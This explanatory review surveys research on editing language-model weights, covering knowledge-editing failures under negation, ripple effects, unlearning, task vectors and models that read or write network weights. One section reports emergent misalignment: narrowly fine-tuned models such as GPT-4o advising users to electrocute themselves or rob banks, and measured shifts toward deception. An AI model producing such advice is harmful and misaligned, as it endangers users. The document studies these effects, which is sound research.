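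Liu and colleagues' own figures for Wiki-Counterfact are an exception to their claim that all nine methods collapse under negation on all four datasets. On that dataset, the nine methods gave the new answer to at most 15% of negated prompts in either model, and AlphaEdit's edits to Llama passed the true-or-false test about as often as they changed the plain answer. But a looser measure makes this exception less encouraging. After "is not", Llama still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 78.2% of the Wiki-Counterfact cases, whereas a model that had learned the new fact should do the opposite.

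More seriously, the tables have no figures for unedited models. Language models often handle negation badly, and an unedited Llama might well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did so 70% of the time, the edit would have replaced one fact with another quite faithfully, including the model's trouble with negation. The true-or-false test likewise needs a count of how often the models accept true statements about facts that nobody has edited. Without these baselines, it's impossible to tell how much of the failure is due to editing.

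### The shortcut hypothesis

Liu and colleagues think that the edits create shortcuts. They compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which an attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a panda until the classifier labels it a gibbon. The attacker makes the smallest change that produces the desired label, and the change need not have anything to do with gibbons. An edit is also a small change chosen to produce a desired output, so it may just link "Darrieux" to "English" without representing that English is her mother tongue.

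The way these models work makes such a link easy to form. They process text from left to right, so the activations at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next, and the edited matrix writes the same value in both cases. This alone is not a fault, since an unedited model also has to retrieve facts about Darrieux before it has processed the rest of the question. Later layers then select the relevant fact. But the search for the new value only tests whether the model outputs "English". A value that encodes English as Darrieux's mother tongue would pass, and so would one that pushes the model towards the word "English" whatever the question.

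*Causal Path Alignment*, by a different group (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), offers more direct evidence. They repeated causal tracing after 100 edits in GPT-2 XL and in Qwen2.5 7B. The MLP outputs at the subject's last token had become far more important to the answer, while those at the end of the relation (such as "is a citizen of") had gained much less importance. The new answer therefore depended mostly on the person named in the question and hardly on what was asked about them, which would also explain why such edits disturb other facts about the same person.

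To avoid the shortcut, *Causal Path Alignment* splits the search in two. It first finds which activations at the end of the relation would make the model give the new answer, then looks for a value at the subject that leads to those activations. The paper reports that this makes edits considerably more specific to the relation. If so, the shortcut results from what the search rewards and is not inevitable when editing weights. Knowing the route by which a model recalls facts can then improve an edit, even when knowing which layer stores them does not.

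Adding examples to the search seems to help less. MEMIT-LTI, one of the nine methods that Liu, Xu and colleagues tested, uses extra examples to keep the edit from overfitting, but Llama edited with it still gave the new answer to 66.9% of negated CounterFact prompts. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to insert negated facts directly. The edited models handled negated text slightly better, but in one of the tests they did worse on text without negation.

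Inserted facts also look different from learned ones inside the model. Benz and colleagues followed GPT-2 XL as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, a word suggesting South Africa first appeared among the ten most likely words at layer 39. After a ROME edit, "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. This is a single example, but *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's edits leave a recognisable mark in the weights. Because the change has rank one, an investigator can work out which layer was edited and use the edited matrix to identify the relation in the edited fact, but nobody can yet look up an ordinary fact in the weights this way.

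Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which complicates editing further. *CRANE* (2026) studied edits to such models that also take images as input. The standard test supplies the words of the new answer and measures how likely the model is to produce them, so the model never reasons first. The edits scored almost perfectly on this test. When the models wrote freely, however, they could reject the inserted fact while reasoning because it didn't match the picture.

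### What a successful edit is evidence of

Much of ROME's success follows from how it works. The search finds a value that produces the new answer, and the formula guarantees algebraically that the matrix returns this value for the chosen key, whatever the matrix held before. The model is therefore expected to give the new answer to the prompt used in the search, so this result provides almost no evidence about whether the original fact was in that layer.

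Hase and colleagues' figures suggest that a successful edit is only weak evidence that the edited layer stores the fact. For a rough estimate, suppose a researcher thinks a layer is equally likely to hold a certain fact or not, and that edits work 99% of the time in a layer that holds the fact and 96% of the time in one that doesn't. A successful edit should then raise the researcher's confidence that the layer holds the fact from 50% to 50.8%.

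Success on paraphrases is better evidence, because the search did not guarantee it. It suggests that the key identifies the subject in a range of sentences. Edits also work best at the subject's last token in models trained in two different ways, which supports the same part of the account. Neither result shows that the value means what the researchers intended, and the negation and true-or-false tests suggest that it often does not.

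A stricter test would not use the search. If a value lists the facts the model has stored about a subject, researchers should be able to compare the values for many buildings in Paris and Seattle, work out which part represents the city, and change only that part of the Space Needle's value. Before running the edited model, they would have to predict how the change would affect its answers to negated questions, true-or-false questions and questions about the building's height. If those predictions were correct, the edit would be much harder to explain as a shortcut, because nobody would have adjusted it until the model produced the right word.

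## Whether a change to one behaviour leaves the others alone

Even an edit that inserts a fact correctly can cause errors elsewhere in the model. If an edit moves a footballer to a new club, the model should also give the player a new home stadium, but the same nationality as before. Researchers call such further changes, wanted or unwanted, ripple effects. An amendment to a specification should have only the wanted ones, whether it concerns a single fact or something as general as a model's character.

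### Facts that should change and facts that should not

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of ripple on RippleEdits, a benchmark that lists the facts related to each edit. They measured the share of dependent facts for which the edited model gives the right new answer, and the share of supposedly unaffected facts that the model had right before the edit and gets wrong afterwards. The table gives the results for GPT-J.

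| Editing method | Wanted changes made | Preserved facts disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

On average, the edits made 62.5% of the wanted changes and disturbed 64.7% of the facts they should have left alone. The 64.7% may be too low, because the total includes facts the model never knew, which cannot count as disturbed. But the facts tested for disturbance were closely related to the edited one, so the damage to an average fact should be much smaller.

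AlphaEdit did worst at preserving neighbouring facts, although it is designed to protect existing knowledge. This is probably because it protects a broad sample of keys, while the facts tested here are often about the edited subject and so share most of its key. GLAME, which plans each edit using a graph of related facts, did best on both measures, so a method can make more of the wanted changes without causing more unwanted ones.

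Huang and colleagues' own method chooses new values for the edited fact and the facts that depend on it together. It limits the change where the keys of preserved facts are nearby, and does not make an edit if the planned values fail a check. On RippleEdits it improved both kinds of result by at least 7%, which suggests that some of the damage was avoidable.

### Predicting which facts are at risk

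The ROME formula gives a reason to expect that editing the value for one key will cause unwanted changes to the values for overlapping keys. In the two-dimensional example, the edit changed the value for a key whose cosine similarity to the edited key was 0.6, but not for a key whose similarity was zero.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested a similar idea on real models. For each fact, they recorded the residual stream at the subject's last token, at the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important. They then compared the cosine similarity of two facts' activations before an edit with how much editing one fact changed the model's output for the other. Across five editing methods and three models, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an earlier gradient-based method.

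Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. Someone planning an edit could still use the measure to find the facts most at risk, which may be unrelated in meaning to the edited fact. In their example, updating a political fact alters an answer about music. The measure makes side effects more predictable but doesn't make the edit more selective, and the prediction comes from activations rather than from reading the weights.

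Some facts are also more fragile than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 Wikipedia facts, connecting two facts if they mention the same person, place or thing. They defined a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the graph with the same answer. To insert a falsehood, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, they used LoRA, a form of training that takes little compute and adds a small low-rank correction to a weight matrix. They then tested the model on facts up to five links away that it had previously got right.

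About 36% of those answers became wrong. In all four models tested, answers about popular facts were more likely to become wrong than answers about obscure ones, even when the update concerned an obscure fact. Updates to popular facts also tended to cause more errors, although this was clear in only one model. The answer became wrong in 64% of pairs with nearly identical names, but these made up less than 1% of all pairs, so similar names explain few of the errors.

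This was unexpected, because other research had found that models learn and retain rare facts less well. One possible explanation is that popular answers are also good guesses. A model that names the United States whenever it is unsure of someone's nationality will often be right, and a small change to its weights may be enough to alter such an answer. Zhang and colleagues reduced the losses by training the model to keep its original behaviour on a small set of popular facts.

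### Removing a whole subject

Unlearning is training meant to remove an entire area of knowledge from a model, such as how to make biological weapons. Standard tests check whether the model now fails questions on that area and still passes questions on general knowledge, so they miss most of the topics in between. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the effects across the whole range.

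They began with 1,273 existing questions relevant to biological weapons and used a language model to identify 584 topics in them. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. After they removed duplicates, 352,961 questions remained. For influenza B, for instance, the nearest articles cover other flu viruses, articles a few hundred places down the list cover subjects like herd immunity, and the most distant have nothing to do with biology.

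All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy most near the target, and the loss shrank with distance at a rate that varied by method. Under ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. As training continued, accuracy on the target topics dropped sharply and then partly recovered under ELM, but kept falling under RMU.

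Some loss of knowledge near the target is intended, and some may be unavoidable, since a model can rebuild dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces. But the methods also removed too little of the target knowledge. Accuracy fell much further on the original weapons questions than on new questions about the same or neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues think the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying knowledge. If so, unlearning can damage knowledge of distant subjects while leaving much of the target knowledge intact.

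### An edit that breaks the model

A single ROME edit sometimes ruins a model's ability to produce ordinary text. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces this to the denominator of the update formula, which multiplies the subject's key by an adjusted copy of itself. In the original code, however, one key was averaged over random texts ending in the subject's name, and the other came from the editing prompt alone.

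The two keys are usually similar, so the mistake does little harm. But when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, the model has no earlier text to process, and the token's activations differ greatly from those for the same word later in a sentence. Suppose the average key is (1, 0), the prompt's key is (0.001, 1), and no adjustment is needed. The product of the two keys is 0.001, while the product of the average key with itself is 1. For the same gap between the old and new values, the mixed version makes an update 1,000 times too large.

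Benz and colleagues reproduced the collapse in GPT-2 XL by editing the model to complete the prompt "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". The model's perplexity rose 50-fold, and the denominator and the size of the update were both off by about three orders of magnitude. An edit that placed Sri Lanka to the south of Australia did not cause a collapse, because "Sri Lanka" takes more than one token. An edit that made Paris the capital of Germany did not cause one either, because "Germany" came in the middle of the prompt.

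Using the same kind of key throughout fixes the problem. In the three models that *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* examined, the worst collapses had raised perplexity to between 10,575 and 26,085. With consistent keys, the highest perplexity after the same edits was between 33 and 71, about the same as after ordinary edits. The side effect therefore came from a programming error and is little evidence of how networks store knowledge.

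### Thousands of edits

Maintaining a model by editing would require many changes to the same weights. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the original program always made GPT-J collapse when it edited one fact after another. The paper identified the same inconsistency between the average key and the prompt's key, and correcting it made the updates orders of magnitude smaller. Using the average key everywhere helped edits carry over to other wordings but made them slightly less successful on the original prompt. Using the prompt's key everywhere had the opposite effect.

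Even without the error, small side effects can accumulate. Suppose each edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting any given fact, independently of the others. After 5,000 edits, about 39% of the other facts would have been corrupted at least once. Edits made with a current method may also be lost at around this scale, as happened with AlphaEdit in the reproducibility study. The Wikipedia graph alone contains more than 400,000 facts, compared with the 5,000 edits here.

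Later training can also cancel the effect of an edit without removing it from the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers edited models' weights to steer their behaviour, then trained the models further. In some cases the behaviour largely reverted, even though training had reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%. Someone who checked only the edited direction in the weights would wrongly conclude that the change was still in effect.

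### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The most striking side effects are on a model's general conduct. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

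Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to a broader set of 48.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that two control groups did not show the effect: models trained on secure code, and models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. The second control used nearly the same code as the main experiment but gave it a different implied purpose, so the broad change cannot be due to the code alone.

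In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make quick money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same areas did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

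The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of that training cannot be the only cause. It appeared under reinforcement learning too, where the model receives only a score for each answer rather than examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Why the change spreads

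To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. They then tested whether strengthening each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most made the original model misbehave. Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

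On this account, emergent misalignment resembles pleiotropy, in that one internal change affects many behaviours. Like the sickle-cell variant, the change may still have a short description, such as "answer as a malicious character would". In a model trained on insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment.

*Follow the Gradient* summarises a 2026 account in which training produces such a broad change because the general solution is more stable than one confined to the training task and reaches a lower loss. This fits how gradient descent works. If every training example shows bad advice about cars, still giving good advice about money does not lower the loss. Confining the change to cars would take an extra mechanism that brings no benefit during training.

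Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether the model could learn the narrow task equally well but stay better aligned in general. They found no strong case of this. They also found that the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Nadaf tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to see whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the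 rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the model before fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

But the model no longer learned to give the bad advice either, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of this drop comes from how it was measured, because the same alignment ratings determine both results. Even so, the experiment gives no evidence that the broad change can be blocked while the narrow one is kept.

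Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights after training, and none removed the misalignment. All three translated the persona from activations into weights in the same rough way, and the result barely overlapped with the weight changes that mattered, so a better translation might succeed. A more basic concern is that the original control did not work in this model. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

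*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that the persona explanation relies on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's activations. The paper instead measures the similarity of representations to test whether the spread of misalignment is surprising given the original model. Baser and colleagues take a similar approach to facts, and overlapping representations may explain both kinds of side effect.

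### How much depends on the network

Most studies of emergent misalignment use different models, data and questions, which makes their rates hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on 3,202 test items, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

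shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose rate rises from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because it has moved half the way to 100%. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the LoRA training could not change how information moves between tokens in 48 of its 64 layers, which Domingues and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for its stability. The other six models still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306, although each combination of model and dataset was trained only once.

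Misalignment also took different forms. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions but still shifted by an average of 0.18 on discrimination. We would not expect such varied results from a single persona that is either on or off, so a model's character may have parts that can change somewhat independently.

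### Adding and subtracting abilities

There is also evidence that training can produce changes that stay fairly separate. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. The resulting list of differences is called a task vector. If training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, its entry in the task vector is 0.12. The general formula for applying the vector is

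new weights = original weights + λ × task vector

where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model, and with λ = −1 the weight in the example becomes 0.38. Subtraction should therefore make the model worse at the task than it was before training.

Ilharco and colleagues used task vectors to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They first trained it on toxic comments, which raised the share of its outputs classified as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model reduced the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random change of the same size had no effect. Training the original model on non-toxic comments was less effective, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

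They had similar success with an image model and eight tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs or handwritten digits. Subtracting a task's vector lowered accuracy on that task by an average of 45.8 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, by only 2.6 points. When they added two task vectors, the model kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of models trained separately on each task. The best model with all eight vectors added kept 91.2%.

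The vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which would help explain why they interfered so little. Those for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, overlapped more. Edited facts follow the same pattern, in that editing one can disturb another only when their keys overlap.

But Ilharco and colleagues measured side effects with only one general test for each model. The unlearning methods in RippleBench had also seemed nearly harmless when earlier researchers checked them with a general knowledge test. A perplexity of 16.9 doesn't show whether subtracting toxicity also made GPT-2 worse at discussing racism or medicine. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting one ability may have unintended effects on the others. It describes a refinement that accounts for each weight's importance when subtracting a tendency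 to make things up.

More recent work has applied weight changes to character traits. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, then uses them to guide further training. This method is more selective than subtracting a whole task vector, but it still relies on training to find the change.

Nadaf's results suggest that misaligned traits do not add up as neatly as image tasks. Nadaf added four LoRA corrections, each trained on bad data from one area, to the same model and measured how much this raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers. The combined corrections raised it by 115.6 nats, less than each of three of the four did alone. Training on bad data from all four areas together raised it by 128.2. Training on harmless data from four areas raised it by 115.2, almost as much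 as the combined corrections, so most of the increase had nothing to do with misalignment.

### Faults of the methods and properties of the networks

Rinberg and colleagues attribute ripple effects mainly to the unlearning method, because the curves they compared were nearly identical across models. They tested ELM in four model families but RMU in only two. The similarity could also come from what the models have in common, since all were ordinary transformers trained on large amounts of text. If such networks generally store related knowledge in overlapping ways, one method would produce similar curves in all of them. The result shows that the choice of method matters, but not that a perfect method would have no side effects.

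Other comparisons suggest that the networks themselves are a cause of the side effects. Overlap measured before an edit predicted the damage from all five methods that Baser and colleagues tested, which is hard to explain if the damage comes only from each method's own faults. In emergent misalignment, the same data and training settings had very different effects on different models.

The network may still be capable of a narrower change. According to *Follow the Gradient*, training favours the broad solution over a narrow one, which implies that a narrow one exists. The breadth of the change also depends on what the training data specify. Six thousand examples of insecure code do not specify how the model should behave outside programming, and presenting the code as teaching material supplies some of the missing information.

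Many of the successful remedies rely on a list of what should stay the same. Huang and colleagues list the neighbours of each edited fact, and Zhang and Wang's group keeps a set of popular facts fixed. This reduces the damage, but only where someone has thought to look for it. A specification would not need such a list, because an amendment would change only what it mentioned or logically affected.

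## Whether understanding the weights allows better edits than training

Someone who understood a network's weights could see which part to change and what else relies on it, so they would not need to list everything that should stay the same. Their edit should match or beat one found by training, and in 2026 several groups produced evidence on whether it does.

### One piece rewritten by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues used their decomposition of the four-layer model to change how it completes emoticons. They wanted the model to predict "o", which makes a surprised face, after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Colons also appear in ordinary text, so the edit could not apply to every colon. They found six pieces in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first characters of emoticons and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere.

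They chose one of these pieces, with read direction V and write direction U, and replaced U. The new matrix is

W' = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

where û is the direction, scaled to length 1, that the model's output matrix associates with "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting UVᵀ removes the old piece, and −αûVᵀ takes its place. The minus sign is needed because this piece's reading, V · x, is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the new piece adds 6û to the residual stream, which pushes the model towards "o". Where the reading is zero, the edit changes nothing.

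Like a ROME edit, this is a rank-one change to an MLP matrix. But ROME searches for a value vector that makes the model give the desired answer, and Bushnaq and colleagues took both directions from the weights. They tried several values of α but did not tune the directions to produce "o". The edit had the intended effect, so their reading of this piece was at least roughly right.

They measured side effects by averaging KL divergence over the 20 tokens on either side of each token where the original piece matters, and separately over general text, excluding the tokens where the piece matters. For comparison, they trained LoRA corrections to the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples, each with one emoticon token and its 40 neighbours. The training rewarded the model for predicting "o" at the emoticon and penalised any change in its predictions for the neighbours.

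The LoRAs trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but larger ones on text in general. Those trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. The measure near emoticons favours the LoRAs, because their training penalised it directly. On text in general, understanding this one piece helped more than 10 examples but less than 947. The LoRAs also relied on the decomposition to find the emoticons they trained on. The decomposition took about 13 billion tokens of training, which is a lot to save a few hundred examples unless people reuse it for many edits.

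Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after seeing that a few pieces seemed to deal with nothing else. But this was also the first readable editing method they tried. A write direction that avoided disturbing the layer between the edited matrix and the output might have fewer side effects. They also suggest training a LoRA whose read or write directions must come from chosen pieces. They think hand edits are most promising where labelled examples are scarce or where someone needs to understand the edit.

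### A language model as the editor

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can read and write the weights of other networks without gradient descent. Astra recognised a network that plays the video game Pong from its weights, and wrote networks that play Breakout and Go. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Astra also repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. In the best-known result, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, and the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

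Astra had very different kinds of help in these experiments. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Matthew Honnibal, who found that only three of the experiments used raw weights alone. In all the experiments on language models, Astra could run Python code, and in the Qwen experiment it could also run the model it was editing. When writing the Go network, it could use at most 50 forward passes, or single runs of the network on an input.

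The MIT group tried most conditions only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed. The group published its logs, which Root.cz describes as including the prompts, replies, code, test results and edited networks. It also reported that Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, although it could when allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

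### The repair of Qwen

According to a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra worked on Qwen's weights through Python and studied the model's answers to practice problems. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours and that Astra tested its hypotheses on maths problems. Astra found that Qwen kept repeating parts of its reasoning, linked this to a direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19, and changed 131,072 weights there.

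The share of Qwen's MATH-500 answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% before the edit to 33.1% afterwards. The share that finished therefore rose by about 60 percentage points, more than enough to account for the 40-point gain in the score. Scores also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, and from 21% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The gain on IFEval is much easier to explain if Qwen had stopped looping than if it had gained mathematical knowledge.

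The MIT group then tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom loops, and the model's maths hardly improved. Its mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault. Like the Transluce fix for comparing 9.11 and 9.9, the Qwen edit therefore removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had. Some of the gain may also be achievable more simply by changing the sampling settings, which control how a program picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Goworek and colleagues cite Curtis Pyke's finding that the gain from the edit shrinks sharply under other settings.

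Blind trial and error would be very unlikely to find a helpful change to 0.016% of 800 million weights, so Astra must have understood something about the fault. But Astra had 20 hours and could run the model, so it is unclear how much of the edit came from reading the weights and how much from testing changes. Showing that understanding beats training would require the edited Qwen to outperform a copy trained to finish its answers to the same practice problems.

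### Repairs with less trial and error

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tried to separate reading weights from trial and error by giving language models 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The models could analyse the weights with code, but they could not use gradient descent or run a network more often than the task allowed. A monitoring program tracked their calculations to catch disguised forward passes.

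The score for each task is

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × D) × (1 − 0.1 × u) × (1 − 0.1 × c)

For a repair, the gain is the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible. D is the drop in performance on a test of other abilities, u is how much of its allowance the edit uses, and c is the share of the computing budget used. If an edit achieves half the possible gain and lowers performance on the other abilities by 0.1, the side effects multiply the score by 0.8, so the score can be at most 0.4. The table gives the average scores of the two best models.

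| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

These scores come from one or two attempts per task and may be too low, because any run that the monitoring program flagged counts as zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had yet done so. Even so, the models were much better at reading and writing small networks than at repairing existing ones. On the language model repairs, none came close to matching a fix fitted by gradient descent. Four of the tasks involved reasoning loops, the fault that Astra had removed from Qwen. Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of these, and Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model from the same family, did so on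 one. GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt them.

This is the most direct comparison so far, and training won, but the conditions were uneven. For half of the 42 tasks, Marasini and colleagues' reference solution used resources that the models lacked, such as a set of prompts for fitting the edit. Such a solution proves that a better edit exists, but not that anyone could find it by reading the weights.

The tasks on impossible edits test the difference between Qwen and Gemma. In some tasks a fault blocks an ability the network has. In others the network never learned the ability, so a small edit cannot supply it and the right response is to leave the weights alone. All three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give. An editor who cannot tell a blocked ability from a missing one has to try the edit to find out whether it works.

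### Networks written without training

The Breakout experiment is much better evidence that Astra can work without trial and error. Astra received the rules and source code of a simplified version of the game, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. It had to write all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without tools. The MIT group's network scored 517, while a network with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method.

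Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the experiment during a three-day sprint, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. On the game Asterix they averaged 66, compared with 53 in the original, and on Seaquest they reached 26, about half the original score. To rule out memorised weights, the researchers also asked for networks for two altered versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515, whereas its network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on them.

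The margin over training is less impressive than it looks. Goworek and colleagues cite other research in which a well-tuned version of PPO scored about 679 on the same game, although the set-up and scoring differed, so the comparison isn't exact. Astra's networks also scored only half to two-thirds as much as the Python programs it wrote to play these games. Earlier models could already write the programs but not the weights. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31.

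Astra seems to design a program and then translate it into weights. In the MIT group's Breakout network, only 815 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. Two track the ball's direction, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Many of the weights are so large that the second layer's neurons act as on/off switches. In a network trained with PPO, by contrast, nearly every weight is in use and the typical size is 0.08.

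Such a network can be translated back into code by reading its weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to do this in Python without running the network, and both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that could not write a strong Breakout network, also managed the translation. These weights are a specification in much the same sense as those of Tracr's compiled transformers, because both began as designs. These results do not show that a trained network could be translated in the same way.

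Other tasks with exact rules may suit the approach too. Willison (2026) describes a project by Drew Breunig, who used Claude Opus 5.5 to build an emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System's 6502 processor into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. The emulator runs Super Mario Bros, though very slowly. Claude could check its work because it had found a public set of tests for the chip.

No such rules exist for recognising handwritten digits. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network to do this, again in one reply and without tools or images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and a trained network of the same architecture reached 96.7%. Astra had designed detectors for strokes, loops and other patches of ink, which worked fairly well for 0s and 1s but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

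Training had a large advantage in this test because it used 60,000 examples, while the other method relied on general knowledge of what digits look like. But that advantage is the usual reason for training a network. Lillicrap and Kording's test for a useful language of weights was whether people could write a capable network directly in it. Astra comes close to passing their test for Breakout but fails it for digits, as their argument about tasks that depend on many particular facts would suggest.

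### What the models understood

The ability to read a trained network is closer to what someone editing its weights needs. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the MIT group's four game-playing networks three times each, and both models named the right game every time. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, accuracy fell to chance, so the models were relying on how the weights were arranged.

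Most of the information was in the first layer. The networks receive the game as a 10 × 10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt explained which channel was which. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that square and channel keep their small starting values. The sizes of the first layer's weights therefore form a map of where things appear. Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can draw this map, and people can then see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

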